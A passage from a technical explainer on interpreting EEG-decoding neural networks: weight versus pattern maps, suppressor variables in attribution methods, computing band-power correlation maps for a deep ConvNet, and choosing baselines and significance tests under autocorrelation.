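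The identity also may not hold exactly on new data. On held-out trials, the residual correlates slightly with the inputs because the estimated weights contain errors. The gap can become large if the recording conditions change. If the noise in the two channels became uncorrelated, the unchanged model's output would correlate with channel 2 at 0.39, while the label's correlation with that channel would stay at zero. Perturbation methods deliberately produce a similar effect by changing each input independently at random, which recovers the weights of a linear model.

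### How badly weights mislead in practice

A two-channel example with convenient numbers proves that weights can mislead, but not how often they do. Haufe and colleagues simulated recordings from 64 channels arranged in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners with opposite signs, and a distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. The signal made up 10% of the data, the distractor 60% and other noise 30%. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each, trained logistic regression classifiers on them, and correlated the weights and patterns with the true layout of the signal.

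The weights of the unpenalized classifier matched the true layout at 0.44. Penalizing the absolute size of the weights raised this to 0.65, and penalizing their squared size raised it to 0.76. The patterns matched at 0.96 to 0.99 for all three classifiers, even though their weights looked different. All three also put large weights on the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were stable from one dataset to the next, so repeating the experiment and testing for significance would have supported the mistaken conclusion that the corner contained signal.

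In the simulation, the covariance between each channel and the label recovered the layout as well as the patterns did, but the correlation scored only 0.87. Correlation divides by a channel's standard deviation, which the distractor had inflated in the upper left corner, so the signal seemed weaker there than in the lower left. However, a large artifact that is slightly related to the label can dominate a covariance map, and Haufe and colleagues recommend looking at correlations in that case.

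With real EEG, nobody knows the true layout of the sources, but we can check the results against physics because the voltage from a small source in the brain spreads over the scalp in a predictable way. Haufe and colleagues extracted five alpha rhythms from five minutes of EEG, recorded while a person sat with eyes closed. The voltages expected from a single source matched the patterns at 0.96 to 0.98 and the weights at 0.27 to 0.56. The weights were largest over the middle of the head even for three rhythms that came from the back. The check works for voltages because they add up linearly on their way to the scalp. It doesn't work for band power, so a band-power map shows which electrodes covary with an activation but can't be read directly as a map of sources.

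Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that these examples all had weak signals. They took five minutes of resting activity recorded by electrodes implanted in a patient with epilepsy, divided it into imaginary trials of two conditions, and added an artificial signal to one condition. This kept the noise realistic while they varied the signal's strength and the number of channels containing it, from 2 to all 38. They then trained a linear support vector machine and a linear variant that favours using few channels.

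Averaged over all settings, the similarity between the support vector machine's weights and the added signal was 0.84 when summarized by channel and 0.66 when compared at every time point (1 is a perfect match). Channels without a signal rarely ranked among the ten highest, and false positives disappeared when the signal was strong. Testing each channel separately also produced false positives, which weakens the case for using it as the standard for judging weights.

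The reply shows that weights are often a fair guide, but a strong signal doesn't guarantee this. In the two-channel example, moving the class means from ±1.5 to ±15 would leave the best weights at (1, 2), because the formula depends on the direction of the difference between the means, not its size. Both classifiers in the reply penalize large weights. When the classes are far apart, such a classifier can reach its margin without cancelling noise, which may be why strong signals helped. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda themselves note that it is hard to tell which situation a real dataset is in.

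### What counts as important

Haufe and his collaborators later tested popular explanation methods, which score the importance of each input to a model's decision. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), they found that many of the methods did poorly on simulated data in which the informative inputs were known. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived formulas for the scores in a two-feature problem much like the one above. The pattern gives the suppressor a score of exactly zero, but three other methods give it a nonzero score: permutation importance, which shuffles a feature and measures the loss of performance; SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over combinations of the other features; and LIME, which fits a small linear model around one example.

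Wilming and colleagues count these nonzero scores as failures because they define an important feature as one that is statistically associated with the label. The scores are correct if the question is what the model depends on, since shuffling channel 2 lowers accuracy by 11 points. Their definition suits a scientist who wants to learn about the brain from the model. Even by that standard, correlating features with the output is safe only for a well-fitted model. In the ridge regression above, channel 2 had a correlation of −0.23 with the output, although that channel has no association with the label.

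A suppressor's score can also have a misleading sign. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-glucose test for diabetes. In their model, an average breakfast raises the reading by 24 points and diabetes by 40. Breakfast is unrelated to diabetes, but for any given reading, a larger breakfast makes diabetes less likely because it accounts for more of the glucose. Shapley values, the quantity behind SHAP, therefore give the carbohydrates in breakfast a negative score, as if a large breakfast protected against the disease. Martin and Haufe argue that distinguishing a suppressor from a protective factor requires causal knowledge, which the data alone do not supply.

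They also criticize the alternative of examining one feature at a time, as a correlation map does. For example, a label might be the product of two independent features, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Neither feature correlates with the label, yet together they determine it. A perfect classifier's output would equal the label, so neither feature would correlate with the output either. The map would miss both features, even though they are informative and the classifier uses them.

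Suppression may not be the main problem in deep networks, however. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs: with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, with a watermark on half of each, and with none. The first network used the watermark, because its performance dropped when the watermark no longer went with the class. But five explanation methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three networks, including the one that had never seen a watermark. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, while whether the watermark had been informative or merely common in training explained at most 3%. The scores mostly reflected what stood out in the image, so a plausible explanation map is weak evidence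 of what a network has learned.

### Patterns for deep networks

A deep network has no single weight vector to convert into a pattern. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) therefore calculated a pattern for each unit from the covariance between its weighted sum and its immediate inputs. Many networks use rectified units, which output zero when the weighted sum is negative. These units have to cancel noise only when the sum is positive, so the researchers estimated one pattern for positive sums and another for negative ones. Their method, PatternNet, works back through the layers to the image, using patterns in place of weights.

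To test a pattern, they subtracted the signal it predicted from the unit's inputs and measured how well a linear model could still recover the unit's sum from the remainder. The better the pattern, the less the model can recover. In VGG-16, a large image classifier, the weights did barely better than random directions in the higher layers, while the patterns did much better in every layer. Noise cancelling similar to suppression therefore seems to be common inside real networks.

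The plain covariance pattern did less well in a second test. Kindermans and colleagues replaced patches of an image with their average colour, starting with the patches that a method scored highest, and measured how fast the network lost confidence in its original answer. The two-part pattern caused the fastest drop by a wide margin. The plain pattern did worse than the weights and beat only a random order. A covariance that describes a linear unit exactly can be a poor guide to a whole network, even when it works for most individual layers.

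PatternNet has difficulty with suppressors that act nonlinearly, according to Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Their method, PatternLocal, approximates the network near one example with a linear model, then uses real data from the same neighbourhood to convert that model's weights into a pattern. In a simulated task where the label depended on the product of two signals, LIME and SHAP gave a suppressor substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) extended patterns to models that add up a separate curve for each feature.

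PatternLocal relates the inputs to the local model's output, not to the recorded label. Gjølbye and colleagues explain that using the label would describe the task instead of the network. The same reasoning justifies correlating features with activations. When Gjølbye and colleagues applied PatternLocal to EEG from imagined movements, the results were physiologically plausible. Plausibility is a weaker test than the simulations, because a network can reach its decisions in a physiologically implausible way, and a method that always highlighted the motor cortex would also produce plausible results.

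## Computing a correlation map for an EEG classifier

A linear model's output gives almost the same correlation map as the labels, but a map of a deep network's hidden activations can show something the label map doesn't. Schirrmeister and colleagues made such maps for each stage of their deep ConvNet. Each map shows the scalp for one frequency band, and the value at each electrode measures how closely that stage's units follow band power there. Making a map requires a series of choices, most of which would change the result if made differently.

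### The recordings and the network

The recordings, known as the High-Gamma Dataset, come from 14 healthy people. Each sat in a dim, electromagnetically shielded room and followed arrows on a screen. In each four-second trial, they tapped the fingers of the left or right hand, clenched the toes of both feet, or relaxed. According to *Decoding Movement-Related Brain Activity*, each person completed roughly 1,000 trials in a laboratory designed to pick up movement-related signals above about 60 Hz. The researchers trained a separate network for each person and tested it on the last two runs of the session, about 160 trials.

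The deep ConvNet has four blocks followed by a classification layer. In each block, convolutional filters ten time points long slide along the signal. A nonlinear function then leaves positive results unchanged and compresses negative ones to stay above −1, and max-pooling keeps the largest of every three neighbouring values. The first block also forms weighted sums across electrodes. Unlike the shallow ConvNet, the deep one has no squaring step or logarithm, so it is not specifically built to compute band power.

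The deep ConvNet classified 92.5% of the test trials correctly, compared with 91.2% for FBCSP, a standard method that computes band power by design. Of the ConvNet's 170 errors, 70 confused the two hands, which is understandable because moving either hand lowers alpha power on both sides of the head. When trained without frequencies below 4 Hz, where eye movements are strongest, the network still reached 91.4%. Its overall average of 84.0% includes a smaller dataset of imagined movements, on which it reached 70.9%.

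These accuracies come from 44 electrodes over the motor cortex. For the maps, Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) used every electrode, as they explain in a supplement to *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for brain mapping and decoding*. They also left out a preprocessing step that divides each voltage by its recent standard deviation. That step would have made the maps harder to read, because a fall in alpha power also lowers the standard deviation, and dividing by a smaller number makes every other band look stronger.

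The networks behind the maps probably had an accuracy a little below 92.5%, since adding the other electrodes lowered accuracy. In *Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks*, Hartmann, Schirrmeister and Ball (2017) trained the same design on all 128 electrodes for the same number of people and obtained 88.6%.

### Choosing the bands and measuring their power

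The first step is to isolate a frequency band at each electrode. Schirrmeister and colleagues computed a frequency profile using a series of bands from 0 to 119 Hz to see where the correlations peaked. For the scalp maps, they used only the alpha, beta and gamma bands.

Fixed frequency boundaries suit some people better than others because the frequency of the alpha rhythm varies from person to person. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning-based electroencephalic diagnosis of tinnitus symptom*, identified each person's dominant frequency between 8 and 13 Hz before comparing alpha power between groups. This prevents a slow alpha rhythm from looking like a weak one, but it makes the feature a slightly different quantity for each person.

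The width of a band also limits how precisely its power can be located in time. The power in a band 6 Hz wide, such as alpha, can't change much faster than about every sixth of a second. In a band 20 Hz wide, it can change about every twentieth of a second. A wider band gives better timing but mixes rhythms that may behave differently.

The second step is to compute the envelope. The researchers used the Hilbert transform, which shifts every oscillation in a signal by a quarter of a cycle. If $u(t)$ is the voltage within the band and $v(t)$ is its shifted copy, the squared envelope is

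$$E^2(t) = u(t)^2 + v(t)^2$$

For a steady oscillation $u(t) = A\sin\omega t$, the copy is $-A\cos\omega t$, and the sum of their squares is $A^2$ at every instant. The squared voltage alone swings between 0 and $A^2$ twice per cycle. Its average over many cycles would work equally well, but its average over a small part of a cycle would depend on which part the window covered.

Band power is also very uneven, so a few moments of high power can dominate Pearson's *r*. Schirrmeister and colleagues removed only trials with voltages beyond 800 microvolts, so many smaller artifacts remained. Suppose power in five windows is 1, 2, 4, 8 and, because of a muscle twitch, 1,024. A unit that computes the base-2 logarithm of power has activations of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, which correlate with raw power at 0.96. If we reverse the activations for the four ordinary windows to 3, 2, 1 and 0, the correlation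 is still 0.96. If we use the logarithm of power as the feature instead, the same reversal lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.84.

The researchers used raw power, the natural choice for their stated aim of testing whether a unit approximates the average squared envelope. Log power would suit the shallow ConvNet better because that network takes a logarithm itself. Computing the correlation with both measures takes little extra work, and a large difference between the results suggests that outliers or a curved relationship are affecting them.

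### Matching the window to the receptive field

The third step is to average the squared envelope over a moving window as long as the unit's receptive field:

$$x(t) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=0}^{R-1} E^2(t-k)$$

Here $R$ is the length of the receptive field in time points, and $t$ is its last point. The formula squares the envelope values before averaging them, so values of 1 and 3 give 5. Averaging first and then squaring would give 4.

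We can calculate $R$ for the deep ConvNet from its design. A convolutional filter of length 10 extends the receptive field by 9 steps, and pooling over three values extends it by 2 more. A step is one time point in the first block, and each pooling makes the next block's steps three times as long. The first block therefore covers 1 + 9 + 2 = 12 time points, and the second covers 12 + 11 × 3 = 45. The table continues the calculation for a sampling rate of 250 readings per second.

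| Block | Time points | Duration | Cycles at 10 Hz (alpha) | Cycles at 81 Hz (gamma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.05 s | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.18 s | 1.8 | 15 |
| 3 | 144 | 0.58 s | 5.8 | 47 |
| 4 | 441 | 1.76 s | 17.6 | 143 |

The classification layer spans two steps of 81 points, which brings the total to 522, the input length in the experiment by Hartmann and colleagues.

A unit in the first block receives only 0.05 seconds of signal, which is half a cycle of a 10 Hz wave. It can't measure the strength of the rhythm well, because a voltage near zero might belong to a weak wave or to a strong one crossing zero. Alpha power also can't be located in time more precisely than about a sixth of a second, so its value in that window depends partly on voltages outside the unit's receptive field. Alpha correlations in the first block should therefore be weak, whatever the network has learned.

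A simpler alternative is to use power over the whole trial, as Dixen and colleagues did. This lowers the correlation for a unit that responds to a shorter window, especially if power changes quickly. Suppose a unit measures power perfectly over a tenth of the trial, and power varies independently from one tenth to the next. Its correlation with whole-trial power is only $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. Real band power changes more slowly than that, so the correlation falls less, but a whole-trial feature still can't show whether a unit follows changes during the trial.

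### Correlating and averaging

The fourth step is to run the network on the original signal, record its activations, and pair each activation with the feature value for the same window. A convolutional filter has one unit per position, so its activations form a series over time. The researchers joined the series from all trials end to end and computed one correlation for each combination of filter, electrode and band.

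A small example with one electrode, one band and two trials shows the rest of the calculation. Each trial has four squared-envelope values: 8, 10, 12 and 10 during rest, and 6, 4, 2 and 4 during a left-hand movement. For units that take two values at a time as input, the moving averages within each trial are 9, 11 and 11 during rest, and 5, 3 and 3 during the movement. The layer in this example has two convolutional filters.

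| | Rest | Left hand | Correlation with band power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band power | 9, 11, 11 | 5, 3, 3 | |
| Filter A, trained | 2, 1, 0 | 4, 5, 6 | −0.98 |
| Filter B, trained | 4, 5, 6 | 2, 0, 1 | 0.98 |
| Filter A, untrained | 3, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 0.33 |
| Filter B, untrained | 2, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 2 | −0.67 |

Both trained filters follow band power closely, but in opposite directions. Their signed correlations average 0, which would suggest that the layer doesn't respond to the band. Schirrmeister and colleagues averaged the absolute values instead, which gives 0.98. The sign of a hidden activation means little, because the next layer can reverse it with a negative weight. But a map without signs doesn't show whether activations rise or fall with power. Signed correlations remain useful for single filters and for the network's output, where a positive value means that the output for a class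 tends to be higher when power is high.

Averaging also hides specialized filters. If one filter out of 100 correlated with alpha power at 0.90 and the other 99 at 0.10, the average would be 0.11. The maximum over filters would reveal the specialized one, but it is more sensitive to chance, because the highest of many correlations may be high by luck. Sorting the filters by their correlation and plotting them all, as the researchers did for one participant, avoids having to choose between the average and the maximum.

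The next step is to subtract the map of a network with random weights, because the architecture alone produces some correlation. In the example, the untrained filters average 0.50, so the map's value at this electrode is 0.98 − 0.50 = 0.48. The last step is to average these differences over participants. The maps can be averaged because each has one value per electrode and band, but averaging activations would be meaningless because the 14 networks have no filters in common. Averaging the maps can still blur a pattern whose position varies between participants.

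In outline, the calculation for one layer is:

```
for each subject:
    for each net in (trained, untrained):
        activations = run(net, signal)
        for each band and electrode:
            power   = squared_envelope(isolate(signal[electrode], band))
            feature = moving_average(power, receptive_field)
            for each filter:
                r[filter] = pearson(feature, activations[filter])
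            map[net][band, electrode] = mean(abs(r))
    difference[subject] = map[trained] - map[untrained]
group_map = mean(difference over subjects)
```

The two series passed to `pearson` must refer to the same windows. Pooling makes this easy to get wrong, because a layer may produce one activation for every 3, 9, 27 or 81 time points, while the moving average has a value at every point.

### Variation within and between trials

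Joining the trials end to end mixes two kinds of variation. Band power differs from one trial to the next, and it also changes during each trial. The numerator of the correlation splits exactly into these two parts:

$$\sum_{j,i}(x_{ji}-\bar{x})(a_{ji}-\bar{a}) = \sum_j n_j(\bar{x}_j-\bar{x})(\bar{a}_j-\bar{a}) + \sum_{j,i}(x_{ji}-\bar{x}_j)(a_{ji}-\bar{a}_j)$$

Here $x_{ji}$ and $a_{ji}$ are the feature and the activation in window $i$ of trial $j$, $n_j$ is the number of windows in that trial, and $\bar{x}_j$ and $\bar{a}_j$ are their averages over that trial. For trained filter A, the numerator is −44, of which −40 comes from the difference between the two trials and −4 from the changes within them.

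The split matters because a unit can correlate strongly with band power by distinguishing the trials, even if it doesn't follow power within each trial. A unit whose activation was 1 throughout the rest trial and 5 throughout the left-hand trial would have a correlation of −0.96 with band power, almost as strong as filter A's. If we first subtract each trial's average from both series, filter A's correlation is still −0.87, while the other unit has no variation left to correlate.

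Schirrmeister and colleagues kept both within-trial and between-trial variation and noted that the method could easily separate them. Within-trial correlations test more strictly whether a unit's activation follows power from moment to moment. They aren't conclusive, because a cue that starts a movement can change both power and activation at about the same time. Between-trial correlations also include slow influences such as drowsiness, which may raise alpha power for many trials in a row.

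The end-to-end series is very long, but neighbouring windows overlap almost completely. In the fourth block, two windows that start one point apart share 440 of their 441 points. The series therefore contains far fewer independent observations than windows, and a significance test that treats each window as independent would find nearly every correlation significant.

### What the maps showed

For one participant, the researchers plotted every convolutional filter's correlations at an electrode over the right motor area. Many filters correlated strongly with power between 7 and 31 Hz, some positively and others negatively. Correlations around 75 Hz were somewhat weaker. Averaging the absolute values gave a frequency profile with clear peaks in the alpha, beta and gamma bands. The peaks are informative because the analysis covered the whole range up to 119 Hz without singling out those bands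 in advance.

The difference between trained and untrained networks grew with depth, and the group maps steadily came to resemble the feature-label maps, which show how band power varies with the recorded classes. By the fourth block, the group and feature-label maps looked very similar. This is a visual judgement, but correlating the two maps across electrodes would easily quantify it.

The researchers also correlated the activations directly with the labels, both by averaging over all filters and by taking the best filter for each class. Both measures rose almost linearly from the first block to the last, so activations in deeper layers more strongly reflected which movement the person was making.

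Some of the growth with depth may occur because units in deeper blocks have longer receptive fields and can measure power more reliably. An untrained network has the same receptive fields, so subtracting its map removes part of this effect. Some of it remains because training can only improve a unit's measurement of alpha power if its receptive field covers enough of the wave.

The comparison also favours the deepest block. For the feature-label map, the researchers averaged power over the last layer's receptive field, about two seconds. The fourth block's windows are nearly as long, but the first block's are about forty times shorter. The researchers also subtracted correlations obtained from an untrained network's predictions, so the feature-label map isn't entirely independent of the network. Recomputing this map with each block's window length would show how much of the convergence comes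 from the features and how much from the activations.

### Why the deepest maps resemble the label maps

A successful classifier has to end up with activations that distinguish the classes. Once they do, they correlate with everything else that distinguishes the classes, whether or not the network computed it. Suppose there are two classes, and an activation $a$ is related to a feature $x$ only through the label $y$. Then

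$$r_{xa} = r_{xy}\, r_{ya}$$

If alpha power correlates with the label at −0.40 at one electrode and −0.20 at another, and the activation correlates with the label at 0.80, the activation's correlations with alpha power will be −0.32 and −0.16. The activation's map is then the label's map multiplied by 0.80. With four classes, each activation's map would be a mixture of the class maps, and the average over filters would still be strong where the classes differ.

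Schirrmeister and colleagues recognized this possibility, so they measured the correlations between activations and labels. In the deeper blocks, these correlations were stronger and the maps looked more like the label maps, which makes the explanation more plausible there. The measurements don't show how much of any feature-activation correlation arises this way.

The fourth-block maps therefore add little for a researcher who wants to know where on the scalp band power changes during a movement, since the feature-label maps are easier to compute and need no network. A disagreement between the two would have been more informative. For example, strong correlations at electrodes around the eyes would have suggested that the network relied on eye movements. The agreement is a useful but weak check against that, because the activations would correlate with the movement-related features to some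 extent whatever the network relied on.

### Learning to measure power from voltages

The maps are more informative about the network itself. Its input was a series of voltages, which average out to about zero over a cycle however strong the oscillation is, so no weighted sum of them can measure band power. The deep ConvNet therefore had to compute something equivalent from its operations.

Its nonlinear function, which returns $z$ for a positive input $z$ and $e^z - 1$ for a negative one, makes this possible. Suppose a convolutional filter has isolated an oscillation of height $A$, and later layers average the function's output over a full cycle. For small $A$, the positive and negative halves nearly cancel, and the average is about $A^2/8$, which is proportional to power. For large $A$, the function stays near −1 for most of the negative half, and the average approaches $A/\pi - 1/2$, which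 rises linearly with the envelope. In either case, the averaged activation rises with the strength of the oscillation and no longer depends on its timing. Max-pooling has a similar effect, since the largest of several neighbouring values tends to be higher when the oscillation is stronger.

Learning to use band power seems to take many examples. Schirrmeister and colleagues compared training on whole trials with training on overlapping two-second windows, which turned each trial into 625 examples with the same label. The windows clearly improved the deep network's accuracy on data without frequencies below 4 Hz, where band power is probably the main source of information. The researchers suggest that seeing the same oscillation at many different shifts kept the network from memorizing its exact timing. The improvement on the full frequency range was not statistically significant.

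### The layer at which a feature appears

A feature-label map has no layers, so only activations can show where in the network a feature emerges. Hartmann and colleagues studied this in the same deep ConvNet. To compare its sensitivity to amplitude (the height of an oscillation) and phase (the oscillation's position in its cycle at a given moment), they altered one or the other in the recorded signals and measured how the activations changed.

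The first block was the most sensitive to phase and hardly responded to amplitude itself. Later blocks shifted from phase to amplitude one frequency band at a time. In the second block, sensitivity to gamma phase disappeared and sensitivity to gamma amplitude reached its maximum and levelled off. The same happened to beta in the third block and alpha in the fourth. The gamma result held for all 14 participants, but in four of them alpha changed in the third block, together with beta.

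*Decoding Movement-Related Brain Activity* offers pooling as an explanation for why the network stopped responding to the phase of gamma first, then beta, then alpha. After the first pooling, the network has about 83 values per second left, which can represent oscillations only up to about 41.5 Hz. The next two poolings lower the limit to about 14 Hz and 4.5 Hz. These three limits fall below gamma, near the bottom of beta and below alpha, respectively. The network could in principle preserve phase by spreading the timing information over several filters, but it doesn't seem to have done so. The order may therefore reflect pooling more than a separate stage learned for each of the brain's rhythms, and pooling over two values instead of three should shift it.

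Hartmann and colleagues also looked for features they had not chosen in advance. For each convolutional filter, they collected the stretches of signal that produced its highest 10% of activations, taking at most one from each trial. They then checked whether a sine wave fitted these stretches better than a straight line. The sine wave fitted better in every block, but only slightly better in the last. Some of the typical stretches in that block began almost flat and then oscillated more and more strongly, and some looked more like the arched waves of the motor cortex's rhythm than sine waves.

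A correlation with average alpha power would only partly capture what such a unit responds to. A window in which the rhythm strengthens can have the same average power as one in which it fades, but the unit responds much more to the first. A researcher could test for this by adding a feature, such as power in the second half of the window minus power in the first. Strongly activating examples can suggest features, and correlations can then check them across all the data, not just the top 10%.

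### Comparing spectra with activations

Later EEG studies have more often compared frequency spectra, which show how much power a signal has at each frequency. Hong and colleagues trained EEGNet, a small convolutional network, to distinguish 11 people with tinnitus from 11 without it, using EEG recorded while they listened to tones. They computed the spectra of the EEG at one electrode, the first layer's weights, and that layer's activations. The activations had relatively more alpha power than the input, and the researchers concluded that alpha activity was the most decisive feature.

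The first layer of EEGNet is linear, so at each frequency its output power is the input power multiplied by a factor that depends only on the weights. The activations therefore contain no information about the network beyond the weights' spectrum. Random weights would pass all frequencies about equally on average, so the layer's stronger response to alpha probably comes from training. But this describes only the first layer, and later layers may not use the alpha activity it passes on.

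Other evidence in the study supports a role for alpha. When participants had to respond to target tones, those with tinnitus had about a quarter as much alpha power before the tones as those without it. A network trained on the alpha band alone reached an AUC of 0.886. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen trial from a patient higher than one from a healthy person, so guessing would give 0.5. But a simpler classifier scored about the same on signals without the alpha band (0.73) as on the alpha band alone (0.76). The other frequencies must also carry information, which a network trained on all frequencies could have used.

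Kwon and Min (2025), in *Deep learning-based electroencephalic decoding of the phase-lagged transcranial alternating current stimulation*, also compared the spectra of activations between classes. They applied weak alternating currents to the scalps of 21 people during a memory task, in two versions that differed in the timing between brain regions. Their EEGNet variant identified with 80.6% accuracy which version a person had received. The weights of its first layer peaked in the lower beta band (13–20 Hz). In that band, the change in the activations' spectrum from before to after stimulation also differed between the two versions.

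That difference was only just significant, at *p* < 0.05. Retraining gave stronger evidence. A network given only the beta band reached 81.1%, as good as with all frequencies, while networks given only theta (4–8 Hz), alpha or gamma reached between 65% and 71%. Beta therefore contains enough information for the task, but these are different networks from the one trained on all frequencies. To find out whether that network follows beta power, a researcher would still have to correlate its activations with beta power across trials, because an average spectrum can't show whether the two rise and fall together.

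Another approach is to search for an input that makes a unit's activation as large as possible. *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (2021) did this for a network that infers a person's sex from EEG. The artificial inputs for the first layer had no distinct dominant frequencies, while those for deeper layers had more theta and alpha power. Inputs for the "male" output unit had a peak at 7–8 Hz that was absent for the "female" unit. Such inputs show what would drive a unit to an extreme, which may lie far outside anything in a real recording, whereas correlations describe how the unit behaves over the range of signals people produce.

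## Separating what was learned from architecture and chance

A unit's activation can correlate with alpha power because of training, because any network of that design would produce the correlation, or by chance. Schirrmeister and colleagues accounted for the network's design by subtracting the correlation map of a network with random weights from the trained network's map. This subtraction can miss real effects of training, and it offers only limited protection against chance correlations.

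### Why random weights follow band power

A convolutional filter with random weights passes some of every frequency, and the nonlinear function and pooling respond to the strength of the result. An untrained unit's activation therefore roughly rises and falls with the signal's total power, which includes alpha power.

Suppose alpha power accounts for a quarter of the variance in total power and varies independently of the rest. A unit that follows total power then correlates with alpha power at $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.50$, even in an untrained network. In real recordings the bands often rise and fall together, for example when an electrode's contact with the skin changes, which strengthens the correlation.

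### What subtraction misses

Subtracting the untrained map works well if training strengthens the correlations of most filters, but it can miss a change of sign. Suppose a filter correlates with alpha power at +0.3 before training and −0.3 afterwards. Its absolute correlation is 0.3 both times, so the difference is zero. Alpha power is as easy to read from the filter as before, but training has clearly changed the filter. If the baseline is the same network before training, researchers can compare each filter with its earlier self and will find a change of −0.6. They can't do this if they drew the random network separately, because its filters have no counterparts in the trained one.

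Averaging can hide an even larger change. Suppose every filter in an untrained layer has a correlation of 0.50 with alpha power. Training then specializes half of them for alpha, which raises their correlation to 0.90, and the other half for other frequencies, which lowers theirs to 0.10. The average is still 0.50, so the map shows no change, but a plot of all the filters would show two groups.

Equal increases in correlation also don't mean equal amounts of learning. A rise from 0.10 to 0.15 increases the share of variance the feature explains from 1% to about 2%, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 increases it from 81% to about 90%. Fisher's transformation, $\operatorname{arctanh}(r)$, stretches the scale near 1, so the first rise becomes 0.05 and the second 0.36.

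### Choosing the baseline

The size of the random weights matters as well as their arrangement. In the deep ConvNet, larger weights make the averaged activation follow the envelope more than the power, so training that only enlarged the weights would still change the correlation with power. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, controlled for this in language models by redrawing each set of weights with the same mean and variance as the trained set. The redrawn networks resembled the trained ones more than networks with the original starting weights did.

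A single random network may also be unusual. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of statistical practice in the field, recommends running the same analysis on $B$ random networks and counting the number $k$ that score at least as high as the trained one. The *p*-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

The smallest possible p-value is 0.5 with one random network and 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20. Random networks need no training, so running 100 of them takes little compute. Retraining the real network from several starting points takes more, but it is the only way to find out whether a result comes from the task or is specific to one training run.

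Another baseline is a network trained on shuffled labels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) shuffled the labels of image datasets and trained networks on them to more than 95% accuracy, which the networks could reach only by memorizing. For EEG, researchers should shuffle the labels between whole trials, so that all 625 windows from a trial still share one label.

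| Baseline | What it shares with the trained network | What the difference reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Design and starting point | Everything training changed, including the size of the weights |
| Random weights of the trained size | Design and size of the weights | How training arranged the weights |
| Training on shuffled labels | Design, inputs and training procedure | The relation between inputs and labels |

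The shuffled-label network may not be the strictest baseline, even though it shares the most with the real one. Umar and colleagues found that hidden layers were less informative after training on entirely random labels than with random weights. Subtracting the shuffled-label network's results could therefore make the real network look better than subtracting an untrained network's results would, so it is safer to report both.

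### How many independent samples there are

The sample correlation between two unrelated series varies around zero. For $n$ independent samples, its standard deviation is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which we can call the chance level. One participant's test trials yield about 100,000 overlapping two-second windows. If the windows were independent, the chance level would be about 0.003. The overlap makes it higher, because when two peaks happen to coincide, so do hundreds of points around them.

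Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, review ways to correct for this. The simplest, which Bartlett published in 1935, uses each series' lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the next. If these are $a$ and $b$, the effective number of samples is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

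With $a = b = 0.99$, the fraction is 0.0199/1.9801, or about 0.01. The 100,000 windows carry about as much information as 1,000 independent samples, and the chance level rises to about 0.03. A correlation has to exceed about 0.06, not 0.006, to be significant at the 5% level. If either series had no autocorrelation, the fraction would be 1 and no correction would be needed.

Bartlett's formula assumes that autocorrelation shrinks by a constant factor with each step. A more general version divides $n$ by the sum, over all lags $k$, of the product of the two autocorrelations:

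$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\sum_k \rho_x(k)\,\rho_a(k)}$$

Suppose both series are moving averages over overlapping windows of $R$ independent values. Windows $k$ steps apart share $R-k$ values, so their correlation is $1-k/R$, and the sum is about $2R/3$. For the 441-point windows of the fourth block, the sum is about 294, so a continuous series of 100,000 windows is equivalent to about 340 independent samples and the chance level is 0.054. The true level is probably higher, because successive values of the squared envelope are not independent either.

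Afyouni and colleagues used functional MRI recordings to correlate the activity of one region in a person's brain with that of 114 regions in a different person's brain. About 6 of the correlations should have been significant by chance. The standard test found 40, and a test that allowed for autocorrelation found 3.

### Shuffling and shifting

Researchers can also estimate the chance level by breaking the link between the two series and recomputing the correlation many times. The usual permutation test does this by shuffling individual samples. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2024) explains that this fails for time series because shuffling destroys the autocorrelation, which makes the shuffled correlations too weak and the real one seem more significant than it is.

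With many trials, it is better to shuffle whole trials, for example by pairing the band power of trial 12 with the activations from trial 85, so that each series keeps its own autocorrelation. According to *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* (2021), a guide to EEG analysis, the number of trials limits the sensitivity of this test, since 10 trials allow at most 100 pairings, but this is not a problem with 160 trials. In cued experiments, however, power and activation may both change at a fixed time after the cue. Mismatched trials share that timing, so the shuffled correlations won't centre on zero. The test then checks whether activations match the power in their own trial better than the power in other trials.

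With one long recording, researchers can slide one series along the other. A circular shift moves the values that fall off one end to the other end, so 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 2, 3, 4, 1. This preserves nearly all the autocorrelation but puts the first and last values next to each other. Yuan and Shou avoid this artificial join by cutting $r$ points from each end of one series and sliding the other by up to $r$ points in either direction. They let $B$ be the number of alignments, including the true one, whose correlation is at least as high as the true alignment's.

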